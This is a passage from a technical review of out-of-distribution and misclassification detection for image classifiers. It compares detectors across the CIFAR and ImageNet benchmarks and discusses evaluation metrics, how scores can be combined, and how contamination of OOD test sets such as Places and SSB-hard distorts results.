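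The rank correlation between the near-OOD results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k for these 19 detectors is only 0.28. Between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1k it is 0.83, despite a fivefold difference in the number of classes and a change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Those two benchmarks share their OOD datasets and type of image, which apparently matter more to the ranking than the number of classes. The correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, which both used a ResNet-18, is 0.53. Many detectors in the middle of the list differ by less than a point, so their exact positions mean little, but KNN's AUROC was 15 points higher than ASH's on CIFAR-10 and 7 points lower on ImageNet-1k.

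MaxLogit's advantage over MSP also depended on the OOD data. For near-OOD inputs, the two differed by at most 0.8 points on each of the four ID datasets. For far-OOD inputs, MaxLogit led by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.3 on ImageNet-1k. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues found the largest gains for blobs and textures and small gains for unfamiliar scenes.

Methods that change how the network is trained lost their advantage on the larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, training the network to recognise image rotations as well as classes gave a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7%, two points above the best post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1k it gave 76.5%, below ASH's 78.2%. Even MOS, which Huang and Li designed for large numbers of classes, scored 72.9% on near-OOD and 82.8% on far-OOD inputs on ImageNet-1k, worse than MSP. These results agree with Roady and colleagues' conclusion, but the comparison isn't quite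 fair, because Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs but, when no official ImageNet version existed, only fine-tuned an existing network for 30. They suggest that training methods might need larger networks or longer training to work at this scale.

Training on altered images was an exception. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1k from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the study. It raised MSP's AUROC by only 1.5 points.

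Covariate shift in the ID test images made detection much harder. Zhang and colleagues expanded the ID test set with blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. MSP's 15-point drop is larger than its 12-point drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k, even though the network and the OOD images stayed the same.

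### Standings in 2026

The best detector on ImageNet depends on the network. Müller and Hein used the same five OOD datasets as Zhang and colleagues, but tested 44 models of many designs. ASH had led on Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, but a version of it had an average FPR95 of 90.7% in Müller and Hein's tests, close to the 95% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH performed worse on transformers. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average FPR95, at 34.9%, and was the best method for 30 of the 44 models. The best method that did not use Mahalanobis distance was ViM, at 41.9%. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of the training features.

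The ranking of detectors can differ even between two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. With Zhang and colleagues' network, which had 76.2% accuracy, MSP beat the original Mahalanobis score by 11 AUROC points on far-OOD inputs and by 21 on near-OOD inputs. With a ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's study that had 80.9% accuracy, the Mahalanobis score did better, with an average FPR95 of 49.5% compared with 72.0% for MSP. The difference in metrics alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

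Newer detectors continue to build on the repaired Mahalanobis score. A 2026 detector, MahaVar, also uses the variance of an input's distances to the different classes. An image that clearly belongs to one class tends to be near some class means and far from others, so its distances vary more than those of an image that resembles no class in particular. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, combine the two quantities without any constant to tune. With d_c(x) for the squared Mahalanobis++ distance to class c, their score, VarRatio, is

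S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

and higher values mean that the input is more likely to be OOD. It beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks. Lee and Kang built VarRatio as a neutral reference point for studying detectors that fit their settings on OOD data, and did not set out to top a leaderboard.

VarRatio's average AUROC was 89.1% over 11 ImageNet networks and 80.8% over six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The result was again better on the larger dataset, but the ImageNet networks were public checkpoints and the CIFAR-100 networks were the researchers' own, so we can't attribute the gap to dataset difficulty alone.

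Many of the strongest networks are pretrained on a larger image collection, such as ImageNet-21k, from which ImageNet-1k is drawn. Ten of the network designs in Müller and Hein's study appear both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With Mahalanobis++ as the score, their average FPR95 was 43.3% without pretraining and 28.4% with it. This 15-point improvement is about twice the average gain from normalising the features, although accuracy was only about 2 points higher with pretraining.

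Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from even broader data, by matching images with captions from the internet. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. Zhang and colleagues gave CLIP the 1,000 ImageNet class names and compared it with a classifier of the same size trained on ImageNet-1k. CLIP was much better at detecting far-OOD inputs, but neither was clearly better on near-OOD inputs. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and it was better than the ImageNet classifier on both kinds of input. They tested CLIP only with MSP and MaxLogit because most existing detectors don't work with this kind of classification. A detector designed for CLIP might do better.

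Image encoders from vision-language models also did well after further training on ImageNet. In Müller and Hein's study, Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 of 22.0% with the largest CLIP model and 24.5% with SigLIP, a similar model. The best result overall was 17.7%, with EVA-02, a large vision transformer.

The "unknown" categories in these benchmarks may not be new to a pretrained network. SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has probably seen labelled examples of them, even though they are not among the classifier's final 1,000 classes. CLIP's training captions probably cover most common objects in the benchmarks too. A detector may therefore be recognising familiar objects outside the 1,000 classes, which is a different task from detecting objects the network has never seen.

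Prior exposure to the test categories doesn't make them easy to detect. In Müller and Hein's results for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 47% to 63% on SSB-hard but only 22% to 39% on NINCO. SSB-hard was harder even though the networks were more likely to have seen its categories, perhaps because those categories are so similar to the training classes. Pretraining may also help by teaching features that separate many kinds of object, including kinds it never covered. Comparing networks with and without pretraining can't distinguish this benefit from the effect of prior exposure.

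To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep some categories out of both pretraining and training. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in their tests on photographs with several objects. Their networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the researchers chose 20 OOD categories outside it, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. This is much harder with CLIP, because researchers would have to search an internet-scale collection of images and captions for every test category.

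## Comparisons that include error detection

Even if an error detector works equally well on easy and hard data, it leaves more wrong answers on hard data because the classifier makes more errors there. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of a classifier's errors and 15% of its correct predictions. If the classifier's error rate is 5%, the system accepts errors on 1% of all inputs and correct predictions on about 81%, so 1.2% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If the error rate is 25%, the system accepts errors on 5% of inputs and correct predictions on about 64%, so 7.3% of the accepted predictions are wrong. To get back to 1.2% without rejecting more correct predictions, the detector would have to reject 97% of the errors.

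AUGRC can be split into a part due to accuracy and a part due to ranking. On a large test set, it equals the chance that, of two random inputs, the first is an error and also has the higher confidence score. With e for the error rate,

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term comes from pairs of two errors, in which the first input has the higher score half the time. The second comes from pairs of an error and a correct prediction. If the detector ranks predictions equally well at both error rates, with an AUROC of 90%, AUGRC rises eightfold, from 0.6% at an error rate of 5% to 5.0% at an error rate of 25%. A claim that error detection gets worse on harder data could therefore mean that the detector ranks predictions less well, that more errors get through, or both.

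### Learning to correct the softmax

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, tested error detectors on an unusually wide range of data. Their method, RED (residual-based error detection), learns to correct the MSP. Each training example gets a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the residual is this target minus the MSP. A Gaussian process then learns to predict the residual. This statistical model bases its predictions on similar examples, comparing both raw inputs and softmax outputs, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If a new input has an MSP of 0.9 and the Gaussian process predicts a residual of −0.3, the RED score is 0.6. For an input unlike any training example, the predicted residual is close to zero, so the score stays close to the MSP.

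The main test used 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of measurements. Among eight methods, RED had the best average rank, at 1.39, and MSP came second, at 2.93. RED was significantly better than MSP in 87 of 122 comparisons and significantly worse in none, with no significant difference in the other 35. These figures use AP-Error, the average precision when errors are the positive class. With AUROC as the metric, RED was significantly better in only 61.

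Trust Score, which checks whether a modified nearest-neighbour classifier agrees with the network, was the best method on several datasets and the worst on others. ConfidNet, a second neural network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class, did worse on datasets with more examples and more features. RED's rank stayed fairly steady across the whole range of datasets.

Qiu and Miikkulainen also tested the methods on larger networks trained on CIFAR images. The table shows AP-Error.

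| Network and data | MSP | Trust Score | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

A detector that guesses has an AP-Error about equal to the classifier's error rate, so AP-Error rises when the classifier makes more mistakes. The higher figures for CIFAR-100 therefore do not mean that its errors are easier to find, and only figures in the same row can be safely compared. RED beat MSP in every row, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. On the UCI data, its advantage was larger when the classifier was accurate or had made few errors to learn from, which suggests that RED helps least where errors are most common.

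In these image tests, every method received the network's logits as input features instead of pixels, so CIFAR-10 had only 10 features and CIFAR-100 had 100. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the methods perform on large images. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that the small number of features is why Trust Score did much better here than in earlier work, which used more.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv were early to test error detection on ImageNet, alongside SVHN and both CIFAR sets, according to *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021). Geifman and colleagues found that networks grow overconfident as training proceeds, especially on easy examples, and that computing confidence scores from earlier snapshots of the network improved AURC.

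### Six datasets under one protocol

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) presents FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares error detectors and OOD detectors on the same classifiers. Its six ID datasets are SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad classes), iWildCam (animal photographs from camera traps) and Camelyon (microscope images of tissue). The table shows the AUROC for separating a pretrained vision transformer's correct predictions from its wrong ones on ordinary test images.

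| Dataset | Accuracy | MSP | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.7% | 90.2% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| BREEDS | 97.9% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| iWildCam | 72.8% | 86.5% | 81.2% | 67.7% |
| Camelyon | 99.6% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 77.9% |

MSP ranks errors somewhat less well on CIFAR-100 and iWildCam than on CIFAR-10. It does about as well on BREEDS, which has much larger photographs, as on CIFAR-10. The smaller convolutional networks in the study showed a similar pattern, with AUROCs of 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 93.8% on BREEDS, 89.1% on iWildCam and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. Large images alone therefore don't seem to make errors harder to detect. The design of the convolutional networks varied by dataset, so small differences in their AUROCs mean little.

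The two OOD scores are worse than MSP on all six datasets. MaxLogit trails by about 2 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but by 5 or 6 on CIFAR-100, BREEDS and iWildCam. One possible explanation is that MaxLogit can give an image that resembles several classes the same score as a clear one. This helps OOD detection on data with many similar classes, but it makes errors on the same data harder to find because the score does not reflect the risk that the classifier chose the wrong class.

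Two scores designed for error detection did worse on iWildCam than on CIFAR-100. With the convolutional networks, ConfidNet's AUROC was 88.9% on CIFAR-100, higher than MSP's, but only 70.8% on iWildCam. Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra "abstain" option, scored 82.1% on CIFAR-100 and 80.2% on iWildCam when the abstain output was used as the score. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

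ConfidNet also illustrates a problem with comparing AUROCs from different classifiers. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 88.9%, compared with 87.5% for the MSP from Monte Carlo dropout. But averaging many dropout runs made the predictions more accurate, at 75.5% compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet. AURC, which reflects both accuracy and the ranking of errors, was 6.7% for dropout and 7.3% for ConfidNet, so dropout let fewer errors through despite ranking them less well.

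Changing the classifier mattered far more than changing the score. On CIFAR-100, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer raised MSP's AUROC from 87.4% to 90.3% and cut its AURC from 7.0% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement in AURC comes from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%. In the ImageNet comparison of 523 classifiers, however, higher accuracy did not reliably come with better ranking.

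Jaeger and colleagues also tested a covariate shift on BREEDS by evaluating the transformer on subtypes of its classes that were missing from its training data. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 75.9%, and MSP's AUROC fell from 94.3% to 78.2%. This 16-point drop in AUROC is larger than the gap between any two datasets in the table. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, which measures unfamiliarity, fell to 63.4%, so the score was of little help in finding errors on the unfamiliar subtypes.

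### A rounding error that hits easy data hardest

The figures in the table depend on numerical precision. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers very close to 1, so the largest softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by roughly 17. MSP gives all such predictions the same score and therefore cannot rank them.

Predicted probabilities round to 1 most often when the classifier is very confident, usually on easy data. Jaeger and colleagues found that 82% of the transformer's probabilities rounded to 1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 30% on CIFAR-100. The effect of this rounding on AUROC was large for some datasets and small for others.

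| Dataset | MSP, 32-bit | MSP, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 90.3% |

Errors look easier to detect on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in 32-bit arithmetic, but harder in 64-bit arithmetic. MaxLogit avoids this rounding problem, so it can appear to beat MSP for that reason alone. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. This precaution matters even more when comparing easy and hard datasets, because rounding affects them unequally.

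### Errors and OOD inputs in the same test

A deployed classifier makes errors and also receives OOD inputs. Kim and colleagues built two benchmarks in which a detector has to separate correct predictions from both.

For the smaller benchmark, Kim and colleagues used two classes from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups as ID data and the other three as near-OOD data. The larger benchmark uses the 200 TinyImageNet classes at full resolution as ID data and 200 related ImageNet classes as near-OOD data. Both also include far-OOD sets such as textures, food or scenes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the smaller benchmark and a much deeper ResNet-152 on the larger one, and compared ten methods. The table gives AURC, first for errors alone and then for errors and OOD inputs together.

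| Method | CIFAR, errors | CIFAR, both | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% | 58.6% |
| ODIN | 8.9% | 80.2% | 4.5% | 59.0% |
| ReAct | 9.0% | 80.2% | 6.7% | 61.8% |
| OpenMax | 16.3% | 76.9% | 5.9% | 62.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 4.7% | 73.2% | 3.0% | 57.0% |

ODIN and ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, did no better than MSP in any column. ReAct did improve the detection of some OOD sets on the ImageNet benchmark. Its AUROC was about 3 points higher than MSP's for scenes, but 12 points lower for food and 2 points lower for near-OOD classes. The ensemble of five networks was the best method in every column. It was also the most accurate, at 79.5% on CIFAR and 84.3% on ImageNet, compared with 74.4% and 81.1% for a single network.

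Outlier exposure, which trains the network on extra images from outside its classes, had mixed effects on errors. On the CIFAR benchmark, it improved the combined AURC to 74.0% but worsened the AURC for errors to 9.4%. On the larger ImageNet benchmark, it improved both, to 57.6% and 3.4%, and raised accuracy by 2 points. Kim and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the method is sensitive to the choice of extra images.

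MSP's AURC for errors is also lower on the ImageNet benchmark, even though that benchmark has five times as many classes and much larger images. However, the ImageNet network had many more layers and nearly three times as many training images per class.

The combined figures need more care. The CIFAR benchmark contains 4,000 ID test images and 29,640 OOD images, so even a perfect detector has to accept a great many failures once it runs out of correct predictions. If p is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, the best possible AURC is

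(1 − p) + p log p

When every test image is counted once, p is about 9% for the CIFAR benchmark and 18% for the ImageNet one. A perfect detector would therefore have an AURC of 70% on CIFAR and 51% on ImageNet, while guessing would give 91% and 82%. MSP covers about 64% of the distance from guessing to perfect detection on CIFAR and about 75% on ImageNet. It did better on the larger benchmark, but by much less than the 19-point gap in its raw AURC suggests.

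The same correction applies to near-OOD inputs. On the ImageNet benchmark, MSP's AURC was 28.3% for separating correct predictions from near-OOD images and 4.2% for separating correct predictions from errors. Part of this gap arises because there were more near-OOD images than errors. On the scale from guessing (0%) to perfect separation (100%), MSP scored about 75% on near-OOD images and 86% on errors, so near-OOD images are harder to catch, but by much less than the nearly sevenfold difference in AURC suggests.

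Ordinary errors make up only about 3% of the failures in the CIFAR benchmark and 5% in the ImageNet one, so the combined score mostly measures OOD detection. On CIFAR, for example, OpenMax's AURC for errors was more than twice MSP's, yet its combined AURC was slightly better. ODIN failed to beat MSP in the combined test even though a mix with so many OOD inputs should have favoured it.

### Which scores lead as classes are added

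In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) asked whether the best score changes with the number of classes. They tested about 20 scores, many in several versions, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a superclass version of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. The classifiers were either VGG-13 networks trained from scratch or pretrained vision transformers.

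They compared ranks instead of raw scores, because AURC and AUGRC values differ so much between datasets. Each test condition forms a block, and the detectors get ranks from best to worst within it. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. For k detectors, N blocks and average ranks Rⱼ, its statistic is

Q = [12N / (k(k + 1))] Σⱼ Rⱼ² − 3N(k + 1)

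The worked example compares six scores for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 across 15 blocks, one for each of five runs of three training methods. GEN, a form of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities, had an average rank of 1.67. A learned confidence score averaged 2.20, MSP averaged 3.07, and energy came last at 5.53. Q is 46.2, and a value this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times if the scores were equally good.

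A second test, Conover's, compares every pair of scores and corrects for the number of comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then draw a graph that links each pair that doesn't differ significantly, and look for cliques, groups in which every score is linked to every other. The top clique in the example contains GEN and the learned confidence score. MSP is outside it because it differs significantly from GEN, although it doesn't differ significantly from the learned score. A score outside the top clique is therefore not necessarily worse than every score in it. The blocks include repeated runs on the same data, so they are not fully independent, and the test may overstate the certainty of small differences.

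For error detection, softmax-based scores such as GEN and MSP led at every class count and with both kinds of network. The leaders for OOD detection changed. With VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, they were energy, MaxLogit and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training examples. With 100 classes, fDBD joined them, a score based on the distance from an input's features to the classifier's decision boundaries. With TinyImageNet's 200 classes, the most frequent winner was CTM (class-typical matching). Writing wₖ for the weights that the last layer uses for class k, it is

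CTM(x) = maxₖ cos(wₖ, h(x))

This score ignores the length of the feature vector and measures only whether it points in the direction of some class.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the changes to the geometry of the features. CTM should work well when the features of each class cluster tightly and the weights point towards the class means. Both were true of the TinyImageNet network. On CIFAR-100, the mismatch between weights and means was four times as large as on TinyImageNet, which favours scores that use the decision boundary. But on CIFAR-10 it was almost the same as on TinyImageNet, so the geometry doesn't change steadily with the number of classes. With only three or four datasets, it is hard to tell a trend from the peculiarities of each network.

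For transformers on the same datasets, the leading OOD scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient in the last layer, and a reconstruction error from kernel principal component analysis. The number of classes mattered here too, with GradNorm doing better with more classes and the reconstruction error with fewer. CTM, which did best for 200 classes with VGG-13, contributed much less, so a rule such as "use CTM when there are many classes" would fail when the network changes.

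### What the superclass version tests

Error detection appears far worse on the superclass version of CIFAR-100 than on ordinary CIFAR-100. The best AUGRC without dropout was 14.6% on the superclass version, compared with 5.4% on the ordinary one. The superclass version looks like an ideal control because it has almost the same images and about a fifth as many classes. Taken at face value, these results would mean that merging similar classes nearly triples the accepted errors.

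The construction of the set is a better explanation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not describe it, but they adopt the FD-Shifts protocol. In that protocol, Jaeger and colleagues drop one of the two vehicle groups because it overlaps with the other, and hold out one class from each of the remaining 19 groups during training. They then test only on the held-out classes. For example, a network might learn "flowers" from roses, tulips, poppies and orchids, then be tested in that group only on sunflowers.

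The AUGRC formula supports this reading. On the held-out classes, the VGG-13 of Jaeger and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.5% and an AUROC of 77.1%, which gives an AUGRC of 15.1%. On ordinary CIFAR-100, its accuracy of 75.1% and AUROC of 87.4% give an AUGRC of 5.5%. Both AUGRC values are close to those Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report. Their superclass results therefore almost certainly measure a shift to unfamiliar varieties rather than the effect of having fewer classes. They also don't conflict with the label-noise study's finding that CIFAR-100 is about equally hard for OOD detection with 20 and 100 labels.

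### The reversal for Monte Carlo dropout

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that Monte Carlo dropout hurts when there are few classes and helps when there are many. The table compares the best AUGRC with and without dropout at test time, leaving out the superclass set. The last column gives the number of OOD datasets, out of eight, on which the best result with dropout was better than the best without it.

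| ID dataset | Classes | Errors, without dropout | Errors, with dropout | OOD datasets won by dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.39% | 0.45% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 9.7% | 9.1% | 8 |

The pattern is regular, but each entry is the best of many combinations of score and training method. On CIFAR-10, the best combination without dropout used a Deep Gamblers network and the best with dropout used a ConfidNet one, so the two differ in training method as well as dropout. For MSP, Jaeger and colleagues found that dropout lowered AURC slightly even on CIFAR-10, from 0.56% to 0.52%. Kim and colleagues found that dropout lowered the AURC for errors by 12% on their 40-class benchmark and by 7% on their 200-class one, so its benefit didn't grow with the number of classes in their tests.

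These gains differ from Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet result, in which dropout did much worse than MSP, probably because the two studies computed the score differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the variation between dropout runs, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged the runs and took the largest probability of the average. Kim and colleagues also tried the variance and found that it did worse. Two results for "Monte Carlo dropout" on large datasets can therefore disagree and both be correct.

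### Combining an error score with an OOD score

If softmax scores are better at finding errors and other scores are better at finding OOD inputs, a rejection rule could use one of each. RED already produces both a corrected confidence, which separates right from wrong predictions, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the correction, which rises for unfamiliar inputs. Qiu and Miikkulainen added artificial OOD inputs to the 125 UCI datasets, and the uncertainty detected them significantly better than the corrected confidence on 100 datasets and significantly worse on 11.

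A system still has to turn the two scores into a single decision. Suppose it knew both quantities exactly. Let r(x) be the chance that the prediction is wrong if x is ID, let ℓ(x) be the ratio of x's probability density under the OOD distribution to its density under the ID distribution, and let t be the number of OOD inputs for every ID input. By Bayes' rule, the chance that accepting x gives a correct prediction is

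(1 − r(x)) / (1 + t ℓ(x))

The ideal ranking follows this quantity, which depends on t. For example, suppose an ambiguous but familiar image has r = 0.30 and ℓ = 0.1, and a clear but unfamiliar one has r = 0.05 and ℓ = 2. With one OOD input for every 20 ID inputs, the chance of a correct prediction is 70% for the familiar image and 86% for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image is safer to accept. With equal numbers of OOD and ID inputs, the chances are 64% and 32%, so the familiar image is safer. The order changes at about one OOD input for every five ID inputs. Even with perfect information about each image, no single ranking is right for every mix. Treating an accepted OOD input as worse than an ordinary error has a similar effect to raising t.

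The choice between existing scores also depends on the mix of errors and OOD inputs. For the CIFAR-100 transformer of Jaeger and colleagues, MSP had an AUROC of 90.3% for errors and 91.9% for CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, while MaxLogit had 84.5% and 94.3%. The AUROC for all failures together is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. MaxLogit has the higher combined AUROC only if more than 71% of the failures are OOD inputs. Because the classifier makes errors on 8.4% of ID images, reaching that share requires about one OOD input for every five ID inputs.

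The CIFAR-10 transformer is wrong on only 1.2% of ID images, and the same calculation with CIFAR-100 as OOD data gives one in twelve. This figure is rough because the two scores differ by only 0.3 points on the OOD images. The direction makes sense, though, because a harder ID dataset produces more errors, and OOD inputs then have to be more common before an OOD score is worth using.

SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), combines the two kinds of score without any OOD examples. With s(x) for a second score that tends to be high on ID inputs, its basic form is

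SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) × (1 + exp(−b(s(x) − a)))

The constants a and b come from ID data. One choice sets a to three standard deviations below the mean of s and b to the reciprocal of the standard deviation. The second factor is then 1.05 for an input with an average s, so familiar inputs are ranked almost as they are under MSP. For an input five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. An unfamiliar input at that distance with an MSP of 0.95 scores −0.42, lower than the −0.31 of a familiar input with an average s and an MSP of 0.70.

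The rule is designed to leave error detection nearly intact and to take effect only when the second score is unusually low. Its effect is limited when an OOD input has an MSP very close to 1, because the first factor is then almost zero and only an extremely low s can push the input down the ranking.

SIRC also has no term for the share of OOD inputs, so its constants in effect assume a fixed share. A test with mostly OOD inputs will favour a rule that penalises unfamiliarity more heavily. The benchmarks of Kim and colleagues have about seven OOD images for every ID image in the CIFAR version and more than three in the ImageNet version. A two-score rule tuned on these benchmarks would reject too many ID images in a system where only one input in a hundred shows an unknown object.

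## Audits of the images used as out-of-distribution tests

The choice of OOD images, like the mix of ID and OOD inputs, can distort a detector's results. Some supposedly OOD images contain objects from the training classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. Other images differ from the training data in sharpness or style as well as class, so a detector can reject them without responding to the new class. A test set can also penalise one type of classifier if its creators picked images that fooled that type.

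### Known objects in OOD images

Suppose an OOD set has 1,000 images, and 400 of them show an object from an ID class. A perfect detector rejects the other 600. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so if the 400 contaminated images score like ordinary ID images, it accepts 380 of them. Its measured FPR95 is 38%, although it has accepted no genuine OOD image. With c for the contaminated share, the limits for a perfect detector are roughly

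lowest FPR95 = 0.95c

highest AUROC = 1 − c/2

The second limit follows because a contaminated image has an even chance of outscoring a random ID image.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test set has 400 contaminated images and 600 genuine OOD images. A strong detector accepts 380 of the contaminated images and 60 of the genuine ones, so its measured FPR95 is 44%. A weaker detector overlooks known objects that are small or in the background, so it accepts only 160 of the contaminated images, along with 180 genuine ones. Its measured FPR95 is 34%, lower than the strong detector's. On the genuine OOD images alone, however, the strong detector's FPR95 is 10% and the weaker one's is 30%.

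Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured how many in-distribution (ID) images appear in the out-of-distribution (OOD) sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. They looked at 400 random images from each set and counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

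| OOD set | Images with ID objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Classes used by Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination comes from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. Places has a "hayfield" category, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species, fungi, largely coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other contamination comes from individual pictures, such as a "striped" texture image that shows a zebra.

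Huang and Li picked the Places images by hand for *MOS* to avoid such overlap. At 59.5% contamination, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57%. Their detector scored lower, at 49.5%, so it must have rejected at least a sixth of the images with known objects. This makes its lead over MSP on Places hard to interpret.

Contamination also complicates the experiment on the number of classes. A photograph of hay is OOD for a classifier trained on 50 classes that don't include hay, but not for one trained on all 1,000. As the number of ID classes grows, more of the same OOD images contain an ID class, which raises FPR95 even if the detector works equally well. Contamination can't explain the whole rise, because MSP's FPR95 also rose steeply on the iNaturalist plants, which are nearly clean.

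Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of removing the contaminated images, using a vision transformer (ViT) as the classifier. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 points for MSP and by 26.3 for Mahalanobis. Removing the images therefore lowered FPR95 by about 7 points more for Mahalanobis than for MSP on both sets.

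A better classifier can score worse on an out-of-distribution test if the test images contain objects from ImageNet classes. In a photograph of a desert road, the ViT recognised a roadside pole, an ImageNet class, with confidence above the threshold, so the test counted a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, so the test counted its rejection of the image as correct.

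### A test set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the contaminated sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, of which 35 came from Species and the rest from collections of food, scenes and indoor objects, and from websites such as Flickr.

They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. An ImageNet label can list several keywords, and they excluded any class that fitted even one. Sumatran orangutans were ineligible because the ImageNet label includes the word "orangutan", although the scientific name in the label refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals were eligible because, unlike sea lions, they have no external ears.

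The three researchers then inspected every image. They saw a ViT's five most likely classes beside each one, to help them remember the 1,000 possibilities. They removed images with a partly visible known object, unclear cases, and images that didn't show the OOD object itself, such as photographs of animal traces. The ViT's suggestions may have made the objects it recognises easier to spot, so any remaining known objects are probably ones it misses.

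The Mahalanobis score with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k performed best on NINCO, but Mahalanobis often did worse with other networks. Only the relative Mahalanobis score and scores based on cosine similarity beat MSP fairly consistently. With the same ViT, MaxLogit's advantage over MSP came mainly from the easier OOD classes and disappeared on the hard ones.

Results differ greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. Even the best combination accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals can be distinguished in principle, since a ViT trained on the finer ImageNet-21k labels identified 92% of them as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions.

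Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k than with the others, and found no substantial difference. This is evidence against the suspicion that pretrained networks do well only because they have already seen the "unknown" categories.

The OpenOOD benchmark now uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its near-OOD data for ImageNet. If its version of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% and an AUROC of about 79% on that set. Subtracting the contaminated images' expected contribution from the SSB-hard results of Müller and Hein's three pretrained networks leaves an FPR95 of 13% to 40% on the genuine OOD images, close to the 22% to 39% on NINCO. Contamination could therefore explain the whole gap in FPR95 between the two sets, even if SSB-hard's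 categories are no harder than NINCO's.

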